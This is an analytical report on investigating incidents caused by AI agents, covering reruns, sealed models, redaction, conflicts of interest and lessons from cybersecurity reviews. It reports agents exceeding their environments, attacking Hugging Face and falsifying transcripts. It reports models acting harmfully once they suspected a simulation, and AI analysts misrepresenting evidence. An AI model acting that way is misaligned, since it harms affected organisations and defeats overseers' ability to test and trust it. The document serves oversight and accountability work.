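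Finding out what caused a behaviour takes more runs than seeing it once. If an investigator suspects that a vague instruction doubled the behaviour's rate from 5% to 10%, they would need about 435 runs with the instruction and 435 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Small samples can also make a change look effective when it isn't. If a model stops in 5.5% of reruns, a set of 50 reruns will contain no stops about 6% of the time, even if nothing has changed.

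These figures assume independent runs, but reruns that start from the same point share everything that came before it. Anthropic noted that in one of its experiments, drawing more answers at the same points would have added little precision. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs from each starting point and *r* is the correlation between them. With 300 reruns, 30 from each of ten points, and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 6.8, so the reruns give about as much precision as 44 independent ones. Adding starting points is usually better than repeating the same one.

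Computing time limits what investigators can rerun. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so 299 complete reruns would take at least about 2,990 hours of model time, though many could run at once. Each repeat of the whole Hugging Face incident would require launching tens of thousands of agents. A more practical experiment would show one agent the message board for the first time, repeat this to count how often it joins in, and then vary its task or the messages it sees.

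### When the model suspects a test

Even many reruns can give the wrong answer if the model recognizes that it is being tested. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 and two newer Claude models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. That statement was true in the simulation but false in the original incident. A model that attacks in a simulation may be reckless, or it may have correctly judged that nobody could get hurt. A model that holds back may do so because it suspects that it is being checked.

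The measured rate can therefore be too high or too low, and investigators can't fix it with a standard correction. Excluding runs in which the model writes that it suspects a test also shrinks the sample. If that happens in 90% of 299 runs, only about 30 remain. Finding no harm in those 30 rules out rates above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, whereas finding none in all 299 would have ruled out rates above 1%. Suspicion may also have affected some of the 30, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

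Restarting the model from the real transcript helps because the transcript contains the responses the model received at the time. But it also contains the model's earlier misconduct, which the model may continue. When Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder came last in the transcript, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. Investigators should try both restarted transcripts and full simulations, and report results separately for runs in which the model's output mentioned a test.

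### The sealed model

On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of a research model and the models derived from it. METR's investigators arrived four days later and were unable to query the model. OpenAI staff were still finding versions from the same family at that point, so it would have been hard to justify switching the model back on for outsiders.

The case for keeping the suspect model sealed weakened once OpenAI had found and isolated the copies. In reruns like Anthropic's, another model writes the outside systems' responses, so no machine carries out the suspect model's commands. The weights could still leak, and the suspect model's output could still help an attacker, but both risks are much smaller than those of giving it working tools and a network.

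Sealing the model may also have limited what OpenAI could learn. OpenAI reported that the safeguards in its products could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure, but it didn't name the model it tested. If it didn't test the research model, the safeguards may be less effective on the model that did most of the damage.

A developer should therefore seal a dangerous model at once but set a date for deciding whether investigators can use it under supervision. Similarly, OpenAI considers case by case whether to re-enable models, with restrictions on their environment, network and prompts. For an inquiry, the model could run on a disconnected machine, without tools, and with questions that the developer and investigators had agreed in advance. If the developer still refuses access, it should explain why, and the investigators should state which of their conclusions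 remain untested.

### Protecting secrets without blocking the inquiry

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Transcripts can contain working attacks and other people's passwords, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Investigators can reduce these risks in several ways, but each makes their work less independent or harder for others to check.

Working on the developer's premises keeps the raw evidence in one place. METR could read unredacted transcripts at OpenAI, but it relied on OpenAI to send its work off-site. The morning after the first visit, OpenAI sent the investigators their own unfinished draft and supporting material. On-site work is a good choice for sensitive transcripts if the investigators control their own notes and the agreement guarantees enough time.

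In a supervised query, the developer's staff run a search or experiment that the investigators specify. For example, METR worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine about 18.8 million entries that it did not directly hold, from a storage area that agents had used as a message board. It found that the entries did not look like deliberate communication. Supervised queries can work well for narrow questions, but they reveal the investigators' line of inquiry to the company and let the company influence the answer. Investigators should write the query themselves, watch it run, and keep the exact command and the full output.

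Escrow means a third party holds an encrypted copy of the weights, or one of the keys needed to decrypt it. This protects against a developer later deleting the model or substituting another version. But a second copy gives thieves another target, and the escrow holder may lack the hardware or software to run the model. It is safer for the developer to keep the encrypted weights and an outside party to hold one of two keys, with a secure place to run the model agreed in advance.

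Investigators with security clearance, or under a strict confidentiality agreement, can see material that the public can't. Ezell and colleagues warn that the people allowed to see confidential data, such as regulators, may lack the expertise to analyse AI incidents. They also see a need for a way to turn private findings into public accountability, such as publishing part of the data. Clearance is most useful when the team includes people who know how to study models and has permission to publish its conclusions.

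Redaction makes publication possible, but it can remove the reasoning behind a number. METR first estimated that 7.5% of the activity was lost to container resets, then lowered the estimate to 3–4% because it considered the first figure too high. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the lower figure, so readers cannot check the adjustment. METR marked the redaction and gave both numbers, so readers can at least see how much the redacted reasoning changed the estimate.

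A public statement about what a company withheld should list the kinds of material removed, who removed them and why, and which findings readers can no longer check. A promise that the conclusions are unaffected is not enough. METR's practice of putting paraphrased reasoning in curly brackets is also worth copying, because it lets readers tell the paraphrase from the agents' own words.

### Using AI to read the evidence

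People could not have read all the evidence in these cases. Many of METR's transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days, and OpenAI raised METR's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR concluded that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI.

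Hugging Face faced the same problem a few weeks earlier and could not use the most capable models. It first tried commercial models, which were Claude Opus and Fable according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines. It finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it would normally have expected, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems.

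METR encountered similar safeguards at OpenAI, which then gave it GPT-5.6 Sol without them. A harmed organization may have no such arrangement with a developer. Hugging Face advises organizations to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model that can run on their own machines. An organization without suitable hardware could arrange in advance for an incident-response company to supply it.

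METR's choice of GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to defend as a long-term practice, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR acknowledged that Sol might have lied in its analysis, and that reading so many transcripts of agents working together might have made Sol more likely to side with them. METR noticed no lies, but was not confident that it would have noticed them.

METR's analysis agents made errors. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. When an agent submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under an innocent description, the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have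 exaggerated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors its AI analysis agents made. It tried to check their work, but they produced well over a thousand pages that were often hard to follow, so it deferred to them substantially. METR's broad findings are probably sound, because a simple text search had selected most of the transcripts and many separate records supported them. Individual anecdotes and exact percentages are less reliable. Anthropic also relied on AI to classify its results and could not check every label. It has more confidence in comparisons between two versions of an experiment than in any single rate, since a classifier that is too strict or too lenient will usually affect both versions.

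Several checks would make this kind of analysis more reliable:

- Have a model from an unrelated developer repeat the most important searches, and have people read the cases where the two disagree. A model with public weights can do this on the operator's premises, so the operator doesn't have to send its transcripts to a competitor.
- Have people read a random sample of the passages that the AI marked as harmless, as well as those it flagged. They should record their own judgement before they see the AI's.
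- Hide some known examples among the transcripts and count how many the AI finds. METR discovered that its search for altered transcripts had missed a case involving the agent that started the message board, which would make a good test for the next search.
- Compare the AI's findings with records it did not produce. METR, for example, asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions to test its reconstructed timeline.

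## Who is too close to the case to investigate it?

GPT-5.6 Sol was a questionable analyst of an attack it had taken part in, and people and organizations can also be too close to an incident. Nearly everyone who knows enough to investigate has a stake in the findings, so excluding them all would leave almost nobody. It is more practical to ask what each investigator stands to gain or lose, and which findings should come from someone else.

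### What each investigator has at stake

The developer has to do part of the work because only it holds the weights and training records. It also has the most to lose, since its findings can help claimants, regulators and competitors. This can affect what it examines and what it concludes. OpenAI's report described the models' behaviour at length but left out the review of how staff had responded. Readers can give more weight to findings that hurt the developer, such as Anthropic's admission that it released the version of Claude Mythos 5 that had skipped the boundary exercises.

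A harmed organization may be tempted to overstate its losses to support a claim for compensation, understate them to reassure customers, or exaggerate the attacker's skill to excuse its own weak defences. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing along with the transcripts, according to Ticong. OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, so the two companies had a business relationship to protect. A harmed organization that competes with the AI's developer may also want to see training data that the inquiry doesn't need.

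Irregular, the contractor that built the test environments in all four of Anthropic's incidents, also works for OpenAI. Representative Casar's office calls it OpenAI's third-party evaluator and credits it with identifying a separate incident. A contractor like this is a valuable witness, but it may have made the mistake itself, and it wants to keep several developers as clients. It should hand over its configuration files and logs, and someone else should decide whose error let the agents reach the outside world.

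Security firms have forensic skills that most AI researchers lack. But one side hires the firm, sets its questions and decides who sees the answers. Often the client's lawyers do the hiring, and then a firm that wants more work has to satisfy them too.

Public agencies may buy a developer's products or want its industry to grow, even though they don't depend on its fees. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The same year, the British department that runs AISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using AI in public services. AISI had a more direct conflict in its own incident because it designed the test, and an agency should not be the only investigator of its own test.

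Nonprofits such as METR have no AI model to sell. They do need developers to let them in again.

### METR's ties to OpenAI

In line with its standard policy, METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free computing credits, using roughly $400,000 worth to analyse OpenAI's evidence. This still made METR dependent on OpenAI, since a developer that wanted a shallower inquiry could supply fewer credits.

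The prospect of future access is harder to dismiss. METR explained that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". Its worry about discouraging other developers affected how it drafted and edited the report and negotiated redactions. OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and in response METR made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR stands by its substantive claims.

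The findings don't suggest that METR protected OpenAI. METR reported that most of the agents established on the message board had joined the attack and that some had falsified their transcripts. But many people will read only the first few pages of a long report, so emphasis and tone matter. Readers can't tell how those pages looked before OpenAI commented. METR could let them judge by publishing its earlier drafts with confidential passages removed, or by leaving sealed copies with an outside party for later comparison.

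Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) was more concerned about OpenAI's conduct, and wrote to the company on September 9 that it may have limited the audit. Either way, METR had an interest in future access. On November 16, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR as one of four organizations whose researchers would assess the company's safety work from inside. This shows how much an evaluator could lose by offending one of the few companies worth evaluating, though it doesn't show that METR softened its August report.

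Individual researchers have ties too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this, but it could still answer "No" to the employment question in AEF-1, an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that assess AI. The question covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so it misses job offers, recent employment and finished consulting work. Bak-Coleman calls the resulting evaluations captured, but a list of ties isn't enough to establish that.

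### The dismissals at OpenAI

An inquiry also depends on the developer's own staff. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and the third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. Korbak had also been METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

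When the dismissals became public on October 1, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. It later told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear policy violations. It gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's October 9 statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

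The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter published on October 8, the three researchers denied leaking to the press and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end METR's work or narrow outsiders' access.

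Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the published evidence which account of Korbak's case is correct. The two may overlap, because he could have had permission to talk to METR and still have broken a rule about how to do it. OpenAI has not said what that rule was. The dismissals came about a month after METR published, so they can't have affected what staff told METR in August, but they could easily affect the next inquiry. An engineer who has read Korbak's account has a reason to answer an investigator's questions as briefly as possible, even if OpenAI's account is correct.

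OpenAI did not end its work with METR, and its staff have strong formal protection. In January, AIWI judged OpenAI's whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). According to OpenAI, the policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. But an engineer who answers questions from an investigator the company invited is doing ordinary work and may not count as a whistleblower.

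### What lawyers do to the written findings

Legal privilege lets a client keep certain communications, and work prepared by or for its lawyers, out of court. US law has two main forms. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and work-product protection covers material prepared in expectation of a lawsuit. Neither covers the underlying facts. Logs, alerts and transcripts that a company creates in its normal work don't become privileged when it sends them to a lawyer. But an expert's written analysis of those records may be protected, so companies often have outside lawyers hire the security firm after a breach.

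US courts have examined this arrangement closely. Capital One, a bank, already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant when a hacker stole data on about 100 million people in the United States. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement for essentially the same services, under which Mandiant reported to them. The bank first paid Mandiant from its existing retainer, and it gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. In 2020, a federal judge ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it, because Mandiant would have written much the same report even if no lawsuit had been expected.

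In 2021, a judge ordered Clark Hill, a law firm whose client had sued it over a hack, to hand over a report prepared for its lawyers. The firm had argued that it ran two investigations, one for business purposes and one for its lawyers, but the judge found no sign that the business investigation had produced any findings about the cause. The lawyers' report was the only real account of what had happened. It also included pages of security recommendations, and Clark Hill had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI.

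Later that year, the convenience store chain Rutter's lost a similar dispute over a report by the security firm Kroll. The contract described Kroll's task as finding out whether a breach had occurred, and the chain's witness testified that he had not expected lawsuits at the time.

Privilege can survive when a company keeps its legal investigation separate from its ordinary one. In 2015, a judge let Target withhold most of the disputed documents from an investigation its lawyers had directed, because a separate team was investigating for ordinary business purposes. A company that learns from these cases might run two proper inquiries and share the findings of one, or it might run only one and keep it as narrow and secret as possible.

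Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, found much of the second response in more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. Lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations, limited their direct contact with the client's staff, and restricted who inside the company could read the conclusions. Some asked for no written report at all. The people who had to repair the systems could therefore end up without a written explanation of what went wrong. Interviews can't show how common each practice is, but they included both people who give such instructions and people who receive them.

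Defenders of privilege reply that firms would write even less down without it. The study gives them some support, because lawyers who doubted that a court would protect a report asked for less writing. If a legislature simply abolished the protection, more of the analysis would probably move into phone calls. That is a reason to protect candour, but the present rules protect it only when a lawyer is in charge and few people see the result.

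Legal privilege is less of a problem for AI incidents in one way, because a transcript exists before lawyers get involved. Privilege is more likely to cover the explanation of that transcript. If the developer's lawyers commission reruns of the model to prepare for a lawsuit, the results may be privileged, and outsiders can't repeat the reruns without the weights. Privilege also discourages companies from exchanging findings, because giving a privileged report to a likely opponent usually ends the protection.

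In the invented case, the insurer's lawyers could still commission confidential advice on what the insurer owes the parts supplier. A second team, with its own instructions and budget, would write an account of the timeline, causes and repairs, and the insurer would intend from the start to share that account. The lawyers could correct errors in it but not remove its recommendations.

### Which remedies would help?

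Payment is the easiest conflict of interest to remove, but METR took no payment and still relied on OpenAI for access, computing resources and permission to publish. The most useful remedies therefore limit the developer's control over the findings.

A right to publish without approval does this most directly. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before outsiders publish them. A delay is reasonable for a working attack, provided it has an end date. Other terms are harder to accept after an incident. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it controls its report but may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model, so the same term would have kept much of METR's report from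 being published. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, but that would not help a harmed organization.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, obtained a better redaction clause. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. An incident agreement should go further and list what the company may remove, such as passwords, personal data and working attacks. A neutral referee should settle disputes by a fixed date.

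Staff testimony needs protection too. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that no standards for such assessments exist yet.

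Apollo also can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule guards against treating an offhand remark as fact, and Apollo may report a refusal. But after an incident, the rule would give OpenAI some control over whether testimony about its own mistakes is published, such as why on-call staff let the June 27 run continue. Investigators should be able to interview any relevant employee without a manager present. The company should promise in writing not to punish truthful answers, and an independent person should review any discipline connected with the inquiry before it takes effect.

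Publishing the terms of an investigation lets readers take a conflict of interest into account, though it doesn't remove the conflict. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This takes little effort, and every investigator should do the same. Transluce also disclosed that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but an operator under investigation should have to give reasons for any rejection, because otherwise it could use the screening to keep out a critic.

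If the two companies appointed the investigator jointly, the harmed organization would have a say in the inquiry. METR's agreement was with OpenAI, so Hugging Face did not have to agree to the seven questions or the dates. If both companies choose the investigator, approve its questions and receive the same draft, neither can narrow the inquiry without the other knowing. They may still share an interest in a mild report, especially if they do business together. Other victims, such as the Modal customer whose sandbox the agents took over, would have no part in the appointment, but they should at least be able to submit questions.

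Pooled funding would make an investigator less dependent on any one company. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, providing the first money. Such a fund could have paid METR's computing bill, but it would not have given METR access to OpenAI. An industry body that chose the recipients could also favour lenient ones. Philanthropic funding isn't automatically neutral either, since Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

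Recusal works for individuals, and the US Cyber Safety Review Board relied on it for members with ties to a case. Older fields have better rules than AEF-1's. Bak-Coleman cites the journal *PNAS*, which treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman also cites two American heart associations, which let a panellist with a tie to an affected company join the discussion but not vote. An AI inquiry could follow the heart associations' rule by letting a former OpenAI engineer explain how the company's logs work, while colleagues without such ties write the findings.

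Recusing individual staff does not help when the whole organization has a tie to one of the parties. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, is one of OpenAI's four assessors, and Anthropic invested in it in 2025. If Anthropic still has that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire. Disclosure alone may be acceptable for Goodfire's research, which is meant mainly to help OpenAI's own staff, but it would be a poor arrangement for deciding which of two rivals caused an accident.

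Finally, each party should be able to attach a dissenting statement that the investigators may answer but not edit. Accident boards already let companies take part in an inquiry and submit their own conclusions. The insurer might accept the timeline but argue that the supplier's weak password contributed, and the supplier might reply that the agent should not have tried to log in. Each would have to cite the record it relies on. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had done this, they would at least have had to explain why they gave different times for the takeover of the Modal customer's sandbox.

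## What does cybersecurity incident response offer?

Appointing an investigator whom both sides accept takes time, so in the first hours after discovering harm, an organization will rely on its existing routine for break-ins, known as incident response. This works quickly on the organization's own systems but gives it no access to anyone else's. When intruders stole US officials' email from Microsoft's cloud in 2023, Microsoft and its customers each held evidence the other lacked, much as OpenAI and Hugging Face did three years later.

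### How a breach investigation normally runs

The harmed organization leads. The current US guidance is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which NIST, the national standards agency, published as SP 800-61 revision 3. It replaced a 2012 guide from a time when most incidents were small and a dedicated team could usually finish within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and it involves managers, lawyers, engineers and outside firms. The new guidance leaves out detailed technical instructions because they change too often, but its recommendations amount to this sequence:

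1. Staff check that the incident is real, estimate its severity and ideally put one person in charge.
2. They call in help if they need it. Many organizations handle basic incidents themselves and bring in an outside firm for others.
3. Responders contain the damage, for example by isolating a machine. An emergency measure may last only hours, until they have something better.
4. They collect records and protect them from alteration. NIST doesn't expect a formal chain of custody every time, because most malware cases never lead to a prosecution.
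5. They work out the sequence of events, the systems involved and the root cause. They also look for the same traces on other likely targets, because a superficial search can let an intrusion continue unnoticed.
6. They remove whatever the intruder left behind, restore the systems and confirm that they work.
7. They notify the people and authorities that laws and contracts require, and may share technical details with other potential victims.

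The steps overlap, and notification in particular should start well before the end. A dispute between companies does call for a chain of custody.

This routine is fast because the organization controls the affected machines. A good response policy specifies in advance who may disconnect or shut down a system, so nobody has to negotiate this during an incident. Responders can also act before they know who the intruder is. In the invented case, the parts supplier can close the account that the insurer's agent used, even if the supplier doesn't know that the insurer exists.

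That control ends at the edge of the supplier's network. Responders at different companies may exchange information, but Nelson and colleagues describe them as "usually peers without authority over each other". The guidance recommends that contracts with suppliers cover incident disclosure and information sharing. Such clauses help a customer whose cloud provider has an incident, but the parts supplier has no contract with the insurer or with the developer of its model.

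### The theft of email from Microsoft's cloud

In May and June 2023, a hacking group with suspected ties to the Chinese government broke into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The main account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and private experts that reviewed major incidents for the Department of Homeland Security.

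The State Department was the first victim to notice. Its security staff saw unusual access to its mail systems on June 15. The next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written for detecting unusual mailbox access, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but they investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft that day.

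The rule depended on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. A licence alone wouldn't have been enough, because the log was enormous and few organizations analysed it in detail. The State Department had used three years of experience with this kind of problem to define what normal access looked like.

Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had used stolen passwords or compromised devices. On June 26 it discovered that they were forging sign-in credentials with a stolen Microsoft key. The State Department could not have found this in its own logs, and Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion until the State Department reported it. In its chronology, the board says Microsoft disabled the key on June 24, two days before discovering the forgery, but doesn't explain how that was possible.

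| Organization | What it could examine | What it could not establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Which of its mailboxes the intruders had opened | How they had signed in |
| Commerce Department | Partial logs from Microsoft, and new activity once Microsoft had turned on extra logging | The full extent of the earlier intrusion |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Victims' devices | Whether Microsoft had the earlier activity right |
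| CISA | The State Department's logs and a partial re-enactment | How the forgery worked in practice, because it lacked the stolen key |
| Microsoft | The forged credentials and the identities of most victims | How or when the intruders had obtained the key |

Missing logs made it harder for the Commerce Department to investigate its intrusion. Microsoft told the department on June 23 that the intruders had taken data two days earlier. Logs later showed that they had first got in on June 6. Microsoft turned on premium logging for the department, but had not collected the earlier records because the department lacked the licence. Microsoft also had internal logs, but gave it only part of what the department requested.

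Bad early advice also wasted time. Microsoft initially suggested that the cause was credentials stolen from devices, so the British agency spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, and the effort turned out to be useless. Microsoft was also reluctant to share information with CISA until it was more certain of the cause, and CISA had to contact Microsoft first. A supplier should share an uncertain explanation early, but label it as a guess and send corrections to everyone who is acting on it.

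In its re-enactment, CISA could not reproduce the forgery without the stolen key, so it signed in normally and copied what the intruders had done next. This established that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the premium log. Investigators who lack a model's weights can similarly replay an agent's recorded actions on a copy of the harmed system. This can show what damage the actions caused, but not why the model took them.

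The government did get some evidence from outside the victims' networks. On June 21 it used legal process to obtain a copy of a server that the intruders had rented from a US company, and analysis of the copy later revealed another compromised State Department account. A private company has no such power over someone else's server, which is another reason to involve the police early.

Some victims mistook Microsoft's notices for spam and ignored them. Don Bacon, a member of Congress, thought the notice looked fraudulent, so he changed his password without using its link. He learned from the FBI a month later that the intruders had been in his account. The FBI eventually decided to notify every account owner it could identify. An AI developer that has to warn hundreds of people could ask a public agency to confirm that its notices are genuine.

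### The correction that took six months

On September 6, 2023, Microsoft published what it called the results of its major technical investigations and said the investigation had concluded. It said the key had been in a file saved after a system crash in 2021, and that the intruders had most probably taken it from there through an engineer's compromised account.

Soon afterwards, Microsoft realized that it had never found a crash file containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November but did not correct its public statement. Early in the review, it told the board that the errors were "not material", and it later cited legal privilege in declining to explain its thinking about a correction. It published a correction on March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the board and eight days before the date on the board's report.

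The error mattered because customers could reasonably have concluded that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw. Microsoft had 46 theories of how the intruders got the key, including an insider and a quantum computer that could break its encryption, and was still investigating them nine months after the intrusion was discovered. Anthropic did much better, replacing its explanation of its own incidents in about six weeks, but both companies first gave outsiders a confident account of a cause they had not established.

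The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It pointed to a series of avoidable errors, such as leaving a 2016 key active long after its planned retirement, and found that other large cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. The Board made 25 recommendations, including that providers give customers basic security logs at no extra charge, keep those logs for at least six months, and promptly correct significant errors in their public statements.

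The board could not establish how or when the intruders had stolen the key, or whether they had taken others. Microsoft did not have the logs that might have answered these questions, and a more powerful investigator could not have recovered them because they never existed. The board therefore recommended keeping access logs for such keys while the keys are in use and for at least two years afterwards. A developer could likewise keep access logs for a model's weights until at least two years after it retires the model.

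Much of the board's account of events inside Microsoft comes from the company's own briefings and written answers. But the board's main criticisms don't depend heavily on trusting Microsoft, because they are based on its admissions, its public statements and comparisons with its competitors.

### How the board worked

President Biden ordered the board's creation in 2021, loosely modeling it on the National Transportation Safety Board. SecurityWeek notes that its members were volunteers and had no regulatory or enforcement powers. Eight federal officials took part in the Microsoft review, along with four people from a bank, a think tank, a security nonprofit and the telecommunications company Verizon.

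This made conflicts of interest hard to avoid. Greene, who led the drafting of Biden's order and later sat on the board, writes in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) that members often had to recuse themselves and that the board could not easily add voting members to replace them. The Microsoft report lists who took part but not who was recused or why. Government members also had conflicts, because CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency had all helped respond to the intrusion and each had an official on the panel that reviewed it. There is no evidence that the panel treated these agencies leniently. AISI had the same kind of conflict when it investigated its own test.

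Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, objected at a Senate hearing in January 2024 that all 15 members of the Cyber Safety Review Board had other full-time jobs (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). She compared this to having the head of the aviation regulator, Boeing's chief pilot and an airline executive investigate a plane crash. She wanted an independent agency with full-time investigators. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, preferred a core of full-time members, with substitutes for those who had to recuse themselves. He warned that a board with no possible conflicts of interest would know too little about the systems it examined. His proposal seems more practical for AI, because many of the people who understand large models have worked for a developer.

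The board also had no power to demand documents or testimony. Wheeler thought it should get subpoena power only once it was independent, because members from industry might otherwise use that power against competitors. John Miller, who represented the technology industry, shared that concern. He also worried that subpoenas would damage companies' cooperation with CISA, and he wanted to wait and see what new incident-reporting rules would provide. Herr replied that such reports are like the tabs on a set of folders, and an investigation needs the contents.

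Greene favours a limited subpoena power that requires approval from outside the board, and expects that companies would cooperate more readily if the board had this power. Microsoft cooperated fully without it, but the next company might not. A subpoena would not solve every problem, however. In the Microsoft case, the board already knew in November that the public explanation was wrong, but it had no way to make Microsoft correct it.

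Critics also questioned the board's choice of cases. Before Microsoft, it had reviewed Log4j, a flaw in widely used software, and Lapsus$, a group of hackers. Miller's members asked why it had picked a group that others had already studied, and he noted that it had never examined the major attack on the software company SolarWinds. Wheeler complained that the first two reports amounted to advice to install updates and use better login checks. The Microsoft report came two months later and addressed much of her complaint by tracing specific decisions and failures. Greene credits it with prompting Microsoft's chief executive to tell staff to put security above other priorities.

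The board never finished its fourth review, which concerned Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US telecommunications companies. On January 20, 2025, a Department of Homeland Security memo ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, though according to TechTarget it didn't mention the board by name. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reports that the department's AI Safety and Security Board lost its members in the same way. The dismissed members could apply to return, according to SC Media's *Trump's disbanding of Cyber Safety Review Board draws ire*. Senators later called for the Cyber Safety Review Board's revival, as Barnabi describes in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*.

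By September 2025 the administration had kept the order that created the board but had appointed nobody to it. The board has probably stayed empty since, given that lawmakers proposed a new cyber and AI review board in November 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

CISA, which coordinated information among agencies and victims in 2023, is weaker as well. About 1,000 of its workers have left, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026), and it is not part of the White House's AI task force, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). A company harmed by an AI agent today can therefore expect less federal help than the State Department had.

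### What carries over to AI

Investigators of AI-caused harm can use shared indicators, such as network addresses, account names and stolen credentials, almost exactly as cybersecurity responders do. These indicators connected the OpenAI and Hugging Face investigations, but identifying the model behind an agent still requires the operator's records.

Severity levels can be used for AI agents too, but the rating should also depend on whether an agent has got past the limits of its environment. Microsoft gave the email theft its highest rating on June 27, 2023, which brought in its senior leaders and board of directors. NIST suggests rating an incident by factors such as the importance of the affected systems and the effect on data. By those measures, OpenAI's alert of June 27, 2026 might have looked minor, because no outside organization had reported any damage. When an agent has got past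 its limits, the on-call staff should have to notify someone with the authority to stop every related run, even if nothing seems broken.

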